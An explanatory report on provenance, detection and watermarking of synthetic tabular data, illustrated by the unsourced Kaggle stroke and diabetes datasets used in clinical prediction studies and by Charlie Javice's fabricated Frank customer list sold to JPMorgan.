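# Tracing synthetic datasets: provenance, ownership and watermarking in healthcare, finance and social science

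## What a synthetic dataset is and what it means to trace one

A synthetic dataset is a table whose rows come from a model or simulator but resemble real records of people, transactions or measurements. Hospitals, banks and statistical offices produce such tables because confidentiality often stops them from sharing the originals. The rows are not supposed to describe any real person, so outsiders can work with them under lighter restrictions. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Synthetic Tabular Data* that a table very close to its source may leak information about the people in the source, and that a table far from its source is a poor substitute.

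Anyone who holds a released synthetic dataset can copy it, rename its columns, sell it or present it as something else, and a column of ages or account balances contains no sign of where the numbers came from. Provenance is the record of a dataset's origin and of what people have done to it since. This record is usually kept in documents or file metadata, which may be lost when the data is copied. Traceability is the ability to link a dataset to its generator, its owner or one of its recipients. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the values themselves that the holder of a secret key can detect. The World Economic Forum's briefing paper *Synthetic Data* (2025) advises organisations to pay for tracing at the outset, because tracing a dataset retroactively can be expensive or impossible.

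### Making a synthetic table

To make a synthetic dataset, an organisation usually trains a generator (the model or program that produces the new rows) on a table of real records, draws as many rows from the generator as it wants, and releases those rows but not the original table. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two further steps before release. Post-processing repairs or removes rows that defy common sense, such as those with a negative age or a married child. An evaluation then checks how useful the table is and how much it reveals about real people.

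Older generators are explicit statistical models. They count how often values occur, alone and in combination, and draw rows that reproduce those counts. One of them, PrivBayes, has been used to publish national data on live births. Much of the later research uses neural networks instead.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses each real row into a short list of numbers with some randomness in it, and a decoder, which rebuilds the row from that list. After training, the operator feeds random lists to the decoder to produce new rows. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a network that turns random numbers into rows with a second network, the discriminator, that classifies rows as real or fake. Both improve during training, which has worked if the discriminator ends up doing little better than guessing. The standard versions for tables, TVAE and CTGAN,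 date from 2019 and are still used as baselines.

Diffusion models generate data by removing noise. In training, the program adds random noise to real data in small steps until almost nothing of the original remains, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a row, the program starts from random numbers, normally drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and the network removes noise step by step until a plausible row is left. Adding noise in small steps doesn't suit categories such as blood type, which can't change by small amounts. *TabDDPM* (2022) adapted the method to tables that mix numbers and categories by using a different noise process for each. *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TabSyn, which converts whole rows into numbers with a VAE, runs diffusion on those numbers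 in fewer than 20 denoising steps, and decodes the result. The random starting numbers matter for tracing because an operator can build a watermark into the rows by choosing them with a secret key.

Large language models can generate synthetic data without being given real records, though some methods fine-tune them on real rows written out as sentences. *Generative adversarial networks vs large language models* (2025) describes preliminary evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4o could produce tables close to real clinical data from a plain-language prompt listing the desired statistics. To build a simulator, a programmer writes rules for how an epidemic spreads or how customers move money, and the program outputs rows as the simulation runs. Hybrid datasets combine synthetic rows with collected ones, so they can't be classed as simply real or synthetic.

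An invented example helps distinguish the problems. A hospital has records of 40,000 diabetes patients, with columns for age, sex, blood sugar, medication and whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. A contractor trains TabSyn on the records and samples 50,000 synthetic rows. The hospital licenses this table to a university, an insurer and a software company, on condition that they don't share it. A year later, a data broker offers 20,000 rows, with new column names, as real patient records from a leading teaching hospital.

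### Measuring usefulness and detection

Utility is how well a dataset serves its use. The common test is to train a model on the synthetic rows and evaluate it on real ones. Here, a model trained on the 50,000 synthetic rows would predict readmission for real patients whose records the contractor had held back, and the hospital would compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on real records. Cormode and colleagues distinguish utility from fidelity, which is how closely the synthetic table's statistics match those of the original. Fidelity can be measured in fairly general ways, but the same table can have high utility for one task and low utility for another. A watermark that alters values may reduce both fidelity and utility.

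Detection needs other measures. A detector normally gives each dataset a score and reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of marked datasets that it reports as marked, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked datasets that it reports as marked. When few datasets are marked, even a low false positive rate can produce more false reports than correct ones. Suppose a data marketplace screens 10,000 tables, of which 20 carry the hospital's mark, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector finds 19 of the 20 marked tables but also flags about 100 unmarked ones.

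AUC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen marked dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC may still detect few marked datasets at the very low false positive rates needed to support an accusation.

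The same measures apply to detectors that separate synthetic data from real data, but people who build generators want the detector to fail. In a classifier two-sample test, they train a classifier to tell real rows from synthetic rows and hope for an AUC near 0.5. *TabSCM* (2026) converts the AUC to a score of 1 − (2 × AUC − 1), which is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it separates the rows perfectly.

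### Four questions about one table

*MUSE* (2025) introduces a watermarking method and lists provenance tracking, ownership verification and misuse detection as uses for it. These are different tasks. Someone looking at the broker's table might want to know whether it is real or synthetic, which generator made it, who has rights in it, or which licensee leaked it, and evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another.

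Whether the rows are real is a statistical question, and how well an investigator can answer it depends heavily on the data available for comparison. The hospital can train a classifier on its own patients and its own synthetic rows. The broker's customer has neither and must use a detector trained on other tables. *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (Kindji, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse detection becomes on unfamiliar tables, using 14 public tables and four generators. When training and testing drew on the same tables, the best detector reached an AUC of 0.92 against TVAE and 0.77 against all four generators mixed. On tables absent from training, its AUC fell to 0.51, and the best alternative reached 0.60. The group's follow-up, *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025), raised the AUC on unseen tables to 0.69, with 66%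 of rows classified correctly, partly by training the detector to ignore features that merely identify the table. This is still far too weak to settle a dispute over a single row. Both studies judged rows one at a time, so a test on the whole table might do better.

People and language models can also look for rows that make no sense. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) showed 20-row samples of census data to two human annotators and two language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted every sample of one dataset correctly in the conditions reported, while Llama 3.1 8B called nearly all of them real. On a second dataset, which used number codes in place of words, Llama called every sample synthetic. Gemini did well there too until the researchers added summary statistics to the prompt; then it called every CTGAN sample real. Each comparison used only eight to twelve samples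 per model, and much stronger models now exist. A more lasting finding is that Gemini and the annotators both relied on contradictions, such as husbands who had never married, which appeared in 4.5% of CTGAN's rows. A careful publisher removes this clue by deleting such rows in post-processing.

Identifying which generator produced a dataset is a separate problem from detecting that the data is synthetic, and the clearest evidence comes from text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them and 29.0% after a rewrite in a different style, where guessing would give about 14%. Detection of generated text stayed almost perfect throughout, but that task was easier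 because the human passages were extracts from company filings and the generated ones were summaries. The distinction between the two problems also applies to tables, where rounding or added noise would be the nearest equivalents of a rewrite, but Armstrong's percentages do not carry over.

Even a correct answer, such as "TabSyn", may be of limited help, because TabSyn's code is public and either the contractor or the broker could have run it. The name is even less informative for the newest generators. *TabFORGE* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pretrained on many datasets that users need only fit to their own table, so two hospitals could easily use the same one. To connect the rows with a particular trained copy, the hospital would need the contractor's stored model and logs, or a watermark added when the rows were generated. The source of data also doesn't reveal its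 quality. When Armstrong used source information to choose passages for retraining, the resulting models degraded about as fast as models trained on passages chosen by a reference model's score, though the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences.

Contracts, dated records of release and the applicable law determine who has rights in the rows, and no statistic computed from the rows can settle it. The hospital collected the records, the contractor built the generator, and the licence limits what the three customers may do. Someone outside the chain may also have a claim. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* that a synthetic dataset made from copyrighted sources without permission may infringe the rights in those sources. Ownership verification, a test a party uses to support its claim that a dataset came from it,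 can help the hospital show that it once held the broker's rows, but not that it was entitled to them.

To trace the leak from the broker's rows, the hospital had to mark each copy differently before the sale. If the university, the insurer and the software company received identical files, the hospital cannot tell from the rows whose copy leaked and has only emails and access logs to go on. If each received a slightly different copy, with its own identifying code in a multi-bit watermark, the hospital may be able to tell from the rows whose copy it was. *TableMark* (2026) describes such a scheme for sellers of synthetic tables and leaves for future work the case where buyers combine their copies to find and remove the marks. Even if the code identifies the insurer's copy, it cannot show whether the insurer sold it or a thief took it from the insurer's server.

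### Threats, and who would trace the data

The first of the two deceptions in the broker's offer is passing synthetic data off as real. Customers have the most direct interest in exposing it, followed by the journals, auditors and regulators who later rely on the customers' results. Zhao and colleagues mention synthetic transaction records that facilitate fraud and inaccurate synthetic patients that mislead clinical decisions. A watermark helps only if someone upstream added one, and a forger who runs a generator privately has good reason not to. Synthetic data can also be mistaken for real data without a forger, when a file loses the label that identified it as synthetic.

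The second deception is to falsely attribute the data to a reputable source. If the broker had made the rows itself and used a teaching hospital's name, the hospital would want to show that the table was not its own. A missing watermark would be weak evidence of this, since somebody might have removed it. Users of the data want positive confirmation of the source. *TDGT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for generating tables, proposes watermarks that would let an organisation verify that a published dataset came from a certified process and that nobody had tampered with it.

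Redistribution that breaches a licence mainly concerns the seller. Even if nobody has lied about what the data are, the hospital wants to know which customer broke the agreement. A false claim of authorship affects the maker more personally. The software company might remove the hospital's name, publish the table as its own product and collect the credit or the fees. The hospital and its contractor would then want evidence that their version came first, as would anyone about to buy a licence from the wrong party. In all these cases, tracing also makes it possible to hold whoever misused or leaked the data to account, a motive Cui and Bi (2026) give in *Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data*.

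### Why tables are harder to mark than images or text

Image watermarks can rely on position. A pixel has fixed neighbours, and a pattern spread over a photograph stays in place when someone copies the file. Halder, Pal and Cortesi, in *Watermarking Techniques*, explain why the same methods fail on databases. Rows form a set with no order, so sorting the hospital table by age destroys any pattern that depends on row numbers. Users also routinely insert, delete and update rows. Image and audio watermarks can hide in changes that people do not notice, whereas a computer reads each table value as it stands. Text tolerates fewer changes than an image, but its words must still come in a certain order, and a long passage offers many choices between equally good words.

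A row offers few such choices. The two-valued sex column in the hospital table carries at most one bit. A readmission column that reads "no" for nine patients in ten carries less than half a bit, and changing it alters the outcome that researchers want to study. Blood sugar can be changed more freely, because a small change in the last decimal rarely matters. Even methods that work well on numbers have trouble with tables that mix numbers and categories. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a watermark shifts a coded gender value to 0.4, but the publisher must round it to 0 to get a valid entry, which removes the shift. Cui and Bi explain that if a discrete value is the same before and after marking, nobody can tell from that value whether the mark is present. Columns also depend on each other, so a change to a patient's diagnosis may contradict the medication beside it and draw attention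 to the edit.

Detecting a watermark therefore requires combining weak evidence from many rows, so a thief can evade detection by keeping only a few. Suppose each marked row agrees with the secret key 60% of the time, and each unmarked row 50% of the time. For n independent rows, the expected surplus of agreements is 0.1n and the standard deviation under chance is 0.5√n, so the surplus is 0.2√n standard deviations. The broker's 20,000 rows would give about 28 standard deviations, which leaves no practical doubt. An extract of 100 rows would give 2, which unmarked data would reach by chance about once in 40 tries. With 20 rows the figure is 0.9, too low for the hospital to identify the table as its own.

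## Healthcare: clinical models built on data of unknown origin

The hospital in the invented example knew it had released a synthetic table and could compare the broker's rows with its own copy. In the best-documented real case from healthcare, nobody has established who made the data or whether it describes real patients. The data consists of two tables, one on stroke and one on diabetes, which researchers used in 125 published studies of models that predict illness.

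### Synthetic patients with a label

Confidentiality is one reason to release synthetic patient records. Yalic's 2025 white paper, *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, also mentions that real records are scarce and that some groups of patients hardly appear in them. For some purposes, synthetic records are a fairly good substitute. In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, a model trained only on synthetic records predicted chronic kidney disease in people with diabetes with an AUC of 0.70, against 0.73 for a model trained on the originals.

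Publishers can label such data clearly. The US Medicare agency calls its synthetic insurance claims SynPUF, for "synthetic public use file", and warns users in the documentation that the files are of very limited use for drawing conclusions about real Medicare patients. Burns, Richardson and Driessens (2024) identified their heart attack and stroke table as synthetic and stated its purpose in the title, *A synthetic dataset for the exploration of survival and classification models*.

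A fuller label for synthetic data describes how the data were generated. *Data-driven clinical decision trees and generative topographic mapping to guide stroke rehabilitation* does this for its 700 synthetic stroke patients. Their severity scores, for example, come from a mixture of four bell curves based on 104 real patients in an earlier study. One curve, centred on 7.7, supplies 20% of the scores, and another, centred on 27, supplies 6%. Readers can see how little real data the scores are based on and decide what to use them for.

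### Two tables with no history

Kaggle is a website where people share datasets and compete to build models from them. Google bought it in 2017, and by the end of 2025 it had 28.5 million registered users, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, was looking for clinical datasets when he came across those on Kaggle and could not find out where they came from. He, his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, and two colleagues examined two that other researchers used heavily.

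The stroke table has 5,110 rows. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, which uses the table, lists columns including age, gender, marital status, occupation, smoking, blood glucose, body mass index, hypertension and heart disease. Another column records whether the person had a stroke, and about 5% of the people did.

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, assessed the documentation with nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. The checklist was first published as TRIPOD in 2015 and updated in 2024 to cover machine learning. The nine items concern where the data came from and how it was collected. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, QUT (2026) reported. The Kaggle pages gave no information on when, where, why or how the records were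 gathered.

These requirements are modest. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* applied the same checklist to 36 studies, and nearly all of them gave their data sources, dates, settings and eligibility criteria. Comparing Kaggle pages with research papers is a little unfair to the users who uploaded the data, but it is fair to the researchers who later published papers using it.

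The rows also look odd. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* mentions thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, whereas real patient data usually has many gaps. Both could have innocent explanations, since someone may have copied rows by accident or deleted incomplete records before uploading the file. Duplicates also arise by chance in a large table whose columns record values coarsely. If two randomly chosen patients have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on every column, a table of 5,000 rows should contain about 12 matching pairs, and a table of 100,000 rows about 5,000. An investigator therefore needs to know how precise the columns are before drawing strong conclusions from the number of duplicates.

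Gibson and colleagues conclude in their published paper that nobody can verify the authenticity of either table and that researchers should not use them. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026) quotes a *Nature* report that oddities in the tables led them to suspect fabrication, but they do not claim to have proved it. Somebody may have produced the rows with a generator, typed them into a spreadsheet, or altered or padded real records. Some coverage mentions synthetic data, but no one has shown that these tables are synthetic.

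### How the tables reached clinics

The 125 studies came from 32 countries, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three of the models. They also found a medical device patent, held by the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, that cites one model. Developers had built 11 other models into computer or phone tools. Two of these tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still publicly available when The Medical Republic published its article.

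Much of what is known about clinical use comes from statements by the models' developers. Retraction Watch describes one paper that named an Indonesian hospital as the future user, another that claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors said they were deploying their model at a local heart clinic. None of these statements includes how many patients a model assessed or whether a wrong prediction harmed anyone.

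A model trained on invented patients can still appear accurate. Researchers normally set aside some rows of a table and test the model on them. If whoever made the table also made up the link between blood glucose and stroke, the test rows contain the same link, and the model will predict them well. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* gives an AUC of 0.847 for the stroke table. That would be respectable for real patients, but if the table is fictitious, it doesn't show how well the model would predict their strokes. Only a test on patients from a known source would expose the problem.

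Gibson and colleagues counted 86 review articles that cite the models. Barnett told Retraction Watch that this has "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the underlying data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a 2024 review, for example, includes ten studies that used Kaggle data alongside three that used electronic health records. Kaggle hosts several stroke datasets, so the ten studies may not all have used the suspect one.

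Retraction Watch found papers whose authors supplied their own origin for the stroke data: clinics in Bangladesh, "prestigious healthcare organizations", clinical volunteers, and health records held by the consultancy McKinsey. Barnett thinks most of these authors were lying, although some may have repeated a mistake from an earlier paper. A milder case is the sample-size paper with the AUC of 0.847, which calls the table "a retrospective cohort", a term for a group of real people whose past records researchers study. The paper uses the rows only to illustrate a statistical method, and invented rows might be adequate for that. But anyone who cites it later can point to a peer-reviewed description of the rows as patients.

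Some researchers then defended their use of the data by pointing to how many others had used it. Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns about one paper on PubPeer, a site where scientists comment on published work, and its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. In July 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, another group defended its choice of the stroke table by noting that more than 100 research articles had used it. The group took this figure from Barnett's own work, where it was meant as a warning.

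### Retractions and a copyright complaint

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles based on the two tables, QUT reported. Editors at *Scientific Reports* did so because the authors could not show where the data came from, without requiring proof of fabrication. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the data, so editors can apply it even when the rows contain no evidence of whether they were fabricated. The process has been slow, however. Barnett and Gibson had asked for expressions of concern, which warn readers of possible problems, on all 124 papers in their first count.

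Kaggle relies on uploaders to describe their own data. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data is legitimate on the platform, that it is meant for benchmarking and development, not medical evidence, and that the two tables break no rules. When Gibson complained, a representative answered that Kaggle was working on ways to highlight synthetic data and that it was unclear what response he wanted. A "synthetic" tag would help with files whose uploaders know and admit how they made them, but it would be a guess on these two. The authors wanted Kaggle to take both tables down, but the stroke table was still online in late July, and researchers were still training models on it.

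Kaggle did remove a different stroke dataset, a collection of face photographs also used to train a published model. Its creator described it as 1,024 images of different patients. Barnett and Gibson found duplicates, children, people with Bell's palsy (a facial paralysis unrelated to stroke) and several film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but this had no effect. He then used a reverse image search to match four of the photographs to a paper in a Canadian dental journal. The journal complained of copyright infringement, and the dataset had been removed by July.

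Barnett says he will use the same approach again, but it depends on finding an owner. A search engine can trace a photograph on the web to its first publication, and so to a rights holder. Nobody has found an earlier publication of the stroke table, and no hospital has claimed its rows. The least documented dataset is therefore the hardest to have removed on these grounds.

The image set's old address now shows an error message that does not explain the removal, and Kaggle did not answer a question about how it informs people who have already used a dataset. At least two papers published in 2026 used the photographs. On 29 June, *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper that had first drawn attention to them and took down its text to protect the people pictured.

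It is unclear how common such datasets are. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes another Kaggle collection, of children's faces gathered from websites about autism, that had appeared in more than 90 papers by December 2025. In July, Barnett's team was planning to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to learn whether the first finds were bad luck or part of "an enormous problem". Gibson told The Medical Republic that a study was already under way to find out how many prediction models are built on data of unknown provenance.

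### Recognising invented patients without a watermark

When a dataset has no watermark, an investigator has to look for features of real data that the forger failed to imitate. In 2023 the ophthalmologists Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent the results of a trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. It produced a table that favoured one operation, although real trials had found similar results for both. *Nature* then asked two biostatisticians to screen the table. They found first names that did not match the patient's sex, no correlation between eyesight before and after surgery, and too many ages ending in 7 or 8.

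The test on final digits needs no medical knowledge. Among 300 adults of widely varying ages, about 60 should have an age ending in 7 or 8, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 90 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected count. People who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits, so the test can also catch human forgers. Data from a capable generator trained on real records will usually pass, because the generator has learned how often each value occurs.

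The crude errors of 2023 have largely disappeared. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* tested three newer language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers in Japan gave each model summary statistics on hip-fracture patients and had it generate 1,000 patient records with 12 variables. The records had no missing values, no negative numbers of days and no scores outside the permitted range. In one of the 3,000 records, rehabilitation began on or after the day of discharge. A screener who relied on such rules would have flagged only that row. The lack of missing values might still raise suspicion, as it did with the Kaggle tables, but a forger can avoid that by deleting a few entries.

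Trained detectors look for subtler patterns, but their error rates on unfamiliar tables are high. The best result from Kindji and colleagues, described earlier, still left about one row in three misclassified. Testing thousands of rows would help less here than it does with a watermark. Unmarked rows agree with a watermark key half the time, so the key holder can measure any surplus against that baseline. But nobody knows in advance what share of the real rows in an unfamiliar table a trained detector will wrongly flag. Suppose it flags 30% of the real rows from one hospital and 50% from another, only because the second hospital rounds its measurements. A new table in which it flags 45% of the rows could then be real or synthetic, and a larger sample would only measure the 45% more precisely.

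Evidence from outside the file is often more useful. An opinion article in the BMJ argues that people who review medical trials should assume fraud until they see evidence to the contrary, such as a trial's registration or ethics committee approval. It recommends a screening checklist of around 40 items, only some of which concern the numbers. An investigator can check a registration or approval with the body that issued it, but the Kaggle tables had no named study to check.

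Researchers who cannot trace a dataset can at least say so. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses 1,000 public records and states that they may be real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic, so it treats them as a benchmark for comparing methods. If the 125 studies had included a similar statement, their readers would have known not to apply the models to patients.

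### What tracing would have changed

If the stroke table came from a generator whose operator watermarks its output, and the watermark survived, the operator could have run its detector to confirm that the rows were synthetic. With access to the detector, Kaggle could have checked the table on the day of the upload. But someone would have had to know which operator to ask, or Kaggle would have had to try many operators' detectors, each with a risk of a false positive.

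Finding no watermark would have revealed very little. Suppose that half of all suspicious tables are synthetic, that a fifth of the synthetic ones carry a watermark, and that a detector finds 95% of the watermarks with no false alarms. Among 100 suspicious tables, it would flag 9 or 10. About 40 of the roughly 90 remaining tables would still be synthetic, so a negative result lowers the chance that a table is synthetic only from 50% to about 45%. A negative result also wouldn't make a table trustworthy, because a person who types invented numbers into a spreadsheet leaves no watermark.

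A documented origin can also help someone recognise reused data and judge what it can support. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) describes how the psychologist Dorothy Bishop received a neuroscience paper to review and could tell from the abstract that it used her own data, brain scans she had published four years earlier in the public repository OpenNeuro. She recognised them without a watermark and, as their first publisher, knew what they could support. The stroke table has no such person who could recognise it and judge its use.

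For medical research, the more direct remedy is to require evidence of a dataset's origin before publication. Dominy reports that Felix Ritchie, who helped devise a widely used framework for safe access to data, has proposed a register of validated datasets. An independent service would certify the data, an accredited registry would store it, and journals would ask for the certificate along with the manuscript. This rule would have stopped the Kaggle studies whether the rows were synthetic, altered or typed by hand.

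Requiring certificates would also cost money and might shut out useful data. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy employs full-time staff to validate the data it adds to its databases, which a free site with more than 550,000 datasets could hardly match. Elizabeth Green, who studies data integrity, told Dominy that locking data away is not necessarily the answer, since an open collection of skin images has helped doctors diagnose very rare conditions. Certificates would also need protection against forgery. Journals would need a way to check that each certificate belongs to its file, because an author willing to invent a clinic in Bangladesh could also attach a genuine certificate to the wrong data.

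## Finance: fabricated records, shared data and resale

In 2021, JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy a company after receiving confirmation that its customer list had 4,265,085 entries. The entries were invented. An outside firm had checked the list before the agreement, but only for the number of rows and whether the fields were filled in. Nobody has established who made the stroke table, but court documents record who made this list, who commissioned it and the day it was delivered.

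### What banks do with synthetic records

Most synthetic data in finance has more ordinary uses, such as training models to detect fraud. In 2023 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up the Synthetic Data Expert Group, a panel from industry, universities and public bodies. The group discusses these uses in the FCA's *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025). Fraudulent payments are rare, so a bank with too few examples to train a model can generate more. Suppose 1,000 of a million card payments are fraudulent. Adding 9,000 synthetic frauds gives the model ten times as many examples, but raises the fraud rate in the data from 0.1% to about 1%. An analyst who later found the file without a label saying that it contained synthetic records would overestimate the fraud rate about tenfold.

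Losing track of synthetic rows can also distort a bank's tests of its own models. If a synthetic row in the training data closely resembles a real payment in the test data, the model has more or less been trained on the answer, and its score will be too high. The group advises firms to investigate any improvement they can't explain.

Money laundering is harder to imitate than card fraud because the evidence often lies in a chain of transfers rather than in any single one. The FCA is working with the Alan Turing Institute and two companies, Plenitude Consulting and Napier AI, to find out how far synthetic data can help develop and evaluate systems that detect laundering. Software testing is less demanding. Testing a new payments program requires account numbers in the right format and tables with the right structure, but the test still works if the average balance is wrong.

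Banks also use synthetic records to let outsiders work on a problem without seeing real customer data. A supplier can use the records to develop a product, though the group notes that data sent outside the bank may need extra safeguards and that a recipient might work out trade secrets from it. In August 2020 a regulator, the FCA, held an event where firms and experts developed synthetic datasets. The event led to a pilot of the Digital Sandbox, a testing environment that the FCA made permanent in 2023.

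### How Frank got four million customers

Charlie Javice founded Frank in 2017 to help students fill in the US Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). The trial judge, Alvin Hellerstein, set out the evidence against her in an August 2025 opinion, which the blog Frank on Fraud (unrelated to the company) reprinted in *Headed To Jail. Judge Denies Charlie Javice’s Bid to Overturn Fraud Conviction* (2025). Frank made no profit, but JPMorgan wanted its customers because the bank had only 4 to 4.5 million in the student market and Javice said Frank had 4.25 million. About 300,000 people met her definition of a customer, which was someone who had opened an account and given their first and last name, email address and phone number.

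The larger number came from Google Analytics, which had recorded 4,265,085 visitors to Frank's website as of February 2021. A spreadsheet that Javice created and her chief growth officer, Olivier Amar, edited gave the same figure as the number of students with a FAFSA application in process. It listed another 2,100,184 students as having completed one, but the trial produced no evidence for that figure.

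JPMorgan asked to check the customer data. Javice refused to hand it over, citing the customers' privacy, so on 1 August 2021 the bank proposed that a third-party data company, Acxiom, confirm that Frank held it. That day she asked Frank's chief engineer, Patrick Vovor, whether he could create a larger list with the same statistical attributes as the real one. On a video call the next day, she and Amar asked him for a file of four million users. When Vovor questioned whether this was legal, Javice replied in words to the effect of "We don't want to end up in orange jumpsuits," according to *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Vovor declined to create the file.

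She then turned to a college friend, Adam Kapelner, a professor of mathematics, data science and statistics at Queens College. She gave him a file of 293,193 real customers, which he used to produce what he called a look-alike dataset, with 14 to 15 invented students for every real one. A real name such as "Adam Kapelner" would become a fake one such as "Jared Kaplan". Javice paid him $18,000, according to American Banker's *Charlie Javice gets seven years for defrauding JPMorgan*. Kapelner sent the look-alike dataset to Acxiom on 5 August. Acxiom reported to JPMorgan the same day that it had received 4,265,085 records, each with a first name, last name, email address and phone number.

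The contractor in the invented example used much the same method for the hospital, and a bank might use a similar one to fill a test system. Kapelner's rows became part of a fraud only because they were falsely described.

Javice and Amar also needed a list they could hand over after the sale, when the bank would want to contact its new customers. They bought records of 4.5 million real students from American Student List for $105,000. Many records had no email address, so Javice had Kapelner buy more data from another supplier, Enformion, to fill the gaps. She told him that the purchased list was Frank's user database.

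On 8 August JPMorgan signed an agreement to buy Frank for $175 million, or about $41 for each claimed customer and $580 for each real one. Javice received more than $21 million for her shares and was due another $20 million for staying on. In January 2022 the bank's marketing staff asked for the customer file. After some delay they received the purchased records with Enformion's additions, along with a recreated copy of Kapelner's synthetic file.

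The bank discovered the problem in July 2022, when it sent a marketing email to the list and 28% of the messages arrived instead of the normal 98%. American Banker reports that the campaign produced ten new checking accounts, after which the bank began an internal investigation. It dismissed Javice and Amar a few months later.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 28 March 2025, after a six-week trial, a jury convicted both of wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud and conspiracy. Hellerstein sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison on 29 September. He also ordered her to forfeit $22.4 million and to pay $287.5 million in restitution, a debt she shares with Amar. Amar received a sentence of 68 months.

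Javice wanted the jury to consider whether a reasonable investor would have verified the data before paying $175 million for the company. Hellerstein declined to give that instruction and held that prosecutors in a criminal fraud case do not have to show that the victim relied on the false statement. A buyer's failure to trace a dataset is therefore no defence for the person who forged it. Fortune (2025) reported that Hellerstein did criticise JPMorgan's checks at sentencing.

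Javice has appealed. In March 2026, Hellerstein also refused her a new trial over his law clerks' links to a law firm that works for JPMorgan (Stempel, 2026, *US judge will not toss Charlie Javice conviction for defrauding JPMorgan*). In early June she was free on bail pending the appeal and offering to double her bond to $4 million if the court would remove her GPS monitor (Lee, 2026, *Jury Found Charlie Javice Guilty Judge Gave Her to 85 Months*). She and Amar are in dispute with JPMorgan over about $2.1 million in legal fees that the bank has withheld (Law360, *JPMorgan, Ex-Frank Execs Clash Over $2.1M In Legal Fees*). JPMorgan is also trying to recover $45 million connected with the purchase, but three investors in Frank told a Delaware court that the bank had waived those claims (Law360, *JPMorgan Can't Reclaim $45M For Frank Fraud, Investors Say*).

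### Why a watermark would probably not have helped

Kapelner's file had no watermark, but one would have been easy to detect. In a table of 4,265,085 independent rows, a mark can be faint enough to hardly change the rows and still be detectable. If marked rows agreed with the secret key 50.5% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance, the surplus would be about 21 standard deviations.

But a watermark helps only if whoever runs the generator adds one, and Javice wanted rows that would pass as real. If she had used a commercial generator that marks all its output, its maker could have recognised the file, but she could have avoided that service. Kapelner had told her the job would take him an hour, and a forger who can write or commission such a short program doesn't need anyone else's generator. JPMorgan's own researchers have since designed a watermark for tables, but a bank can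 mark only the data it produces itself, which excludes any data it buys.

A cautious data scientist could still watermark the data without telling the client, and later use the watermark to show that the rows were synthetic, whatever the client had called them. In August 2021, a watermark would have stopped the sale only if Acxiom had known whose detector to run, but its task was to confirm that the fields existed.

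The purchased list was harder to detect because its rows described real students, though not Frank's customers, so no test for synthetic data would have flagged them. American Student List could have recognised its own records by comparing them with its files, or by looking for a mark if it had added one, but JPMorgan knew of no link between the company and Frank and so had no reason to contact it. Invoices were not a reliable guide either. Amar asked another data seller, Exact Data, to remove the number of records from its invoice, and American Student List's final invoice also omitted the quantity.

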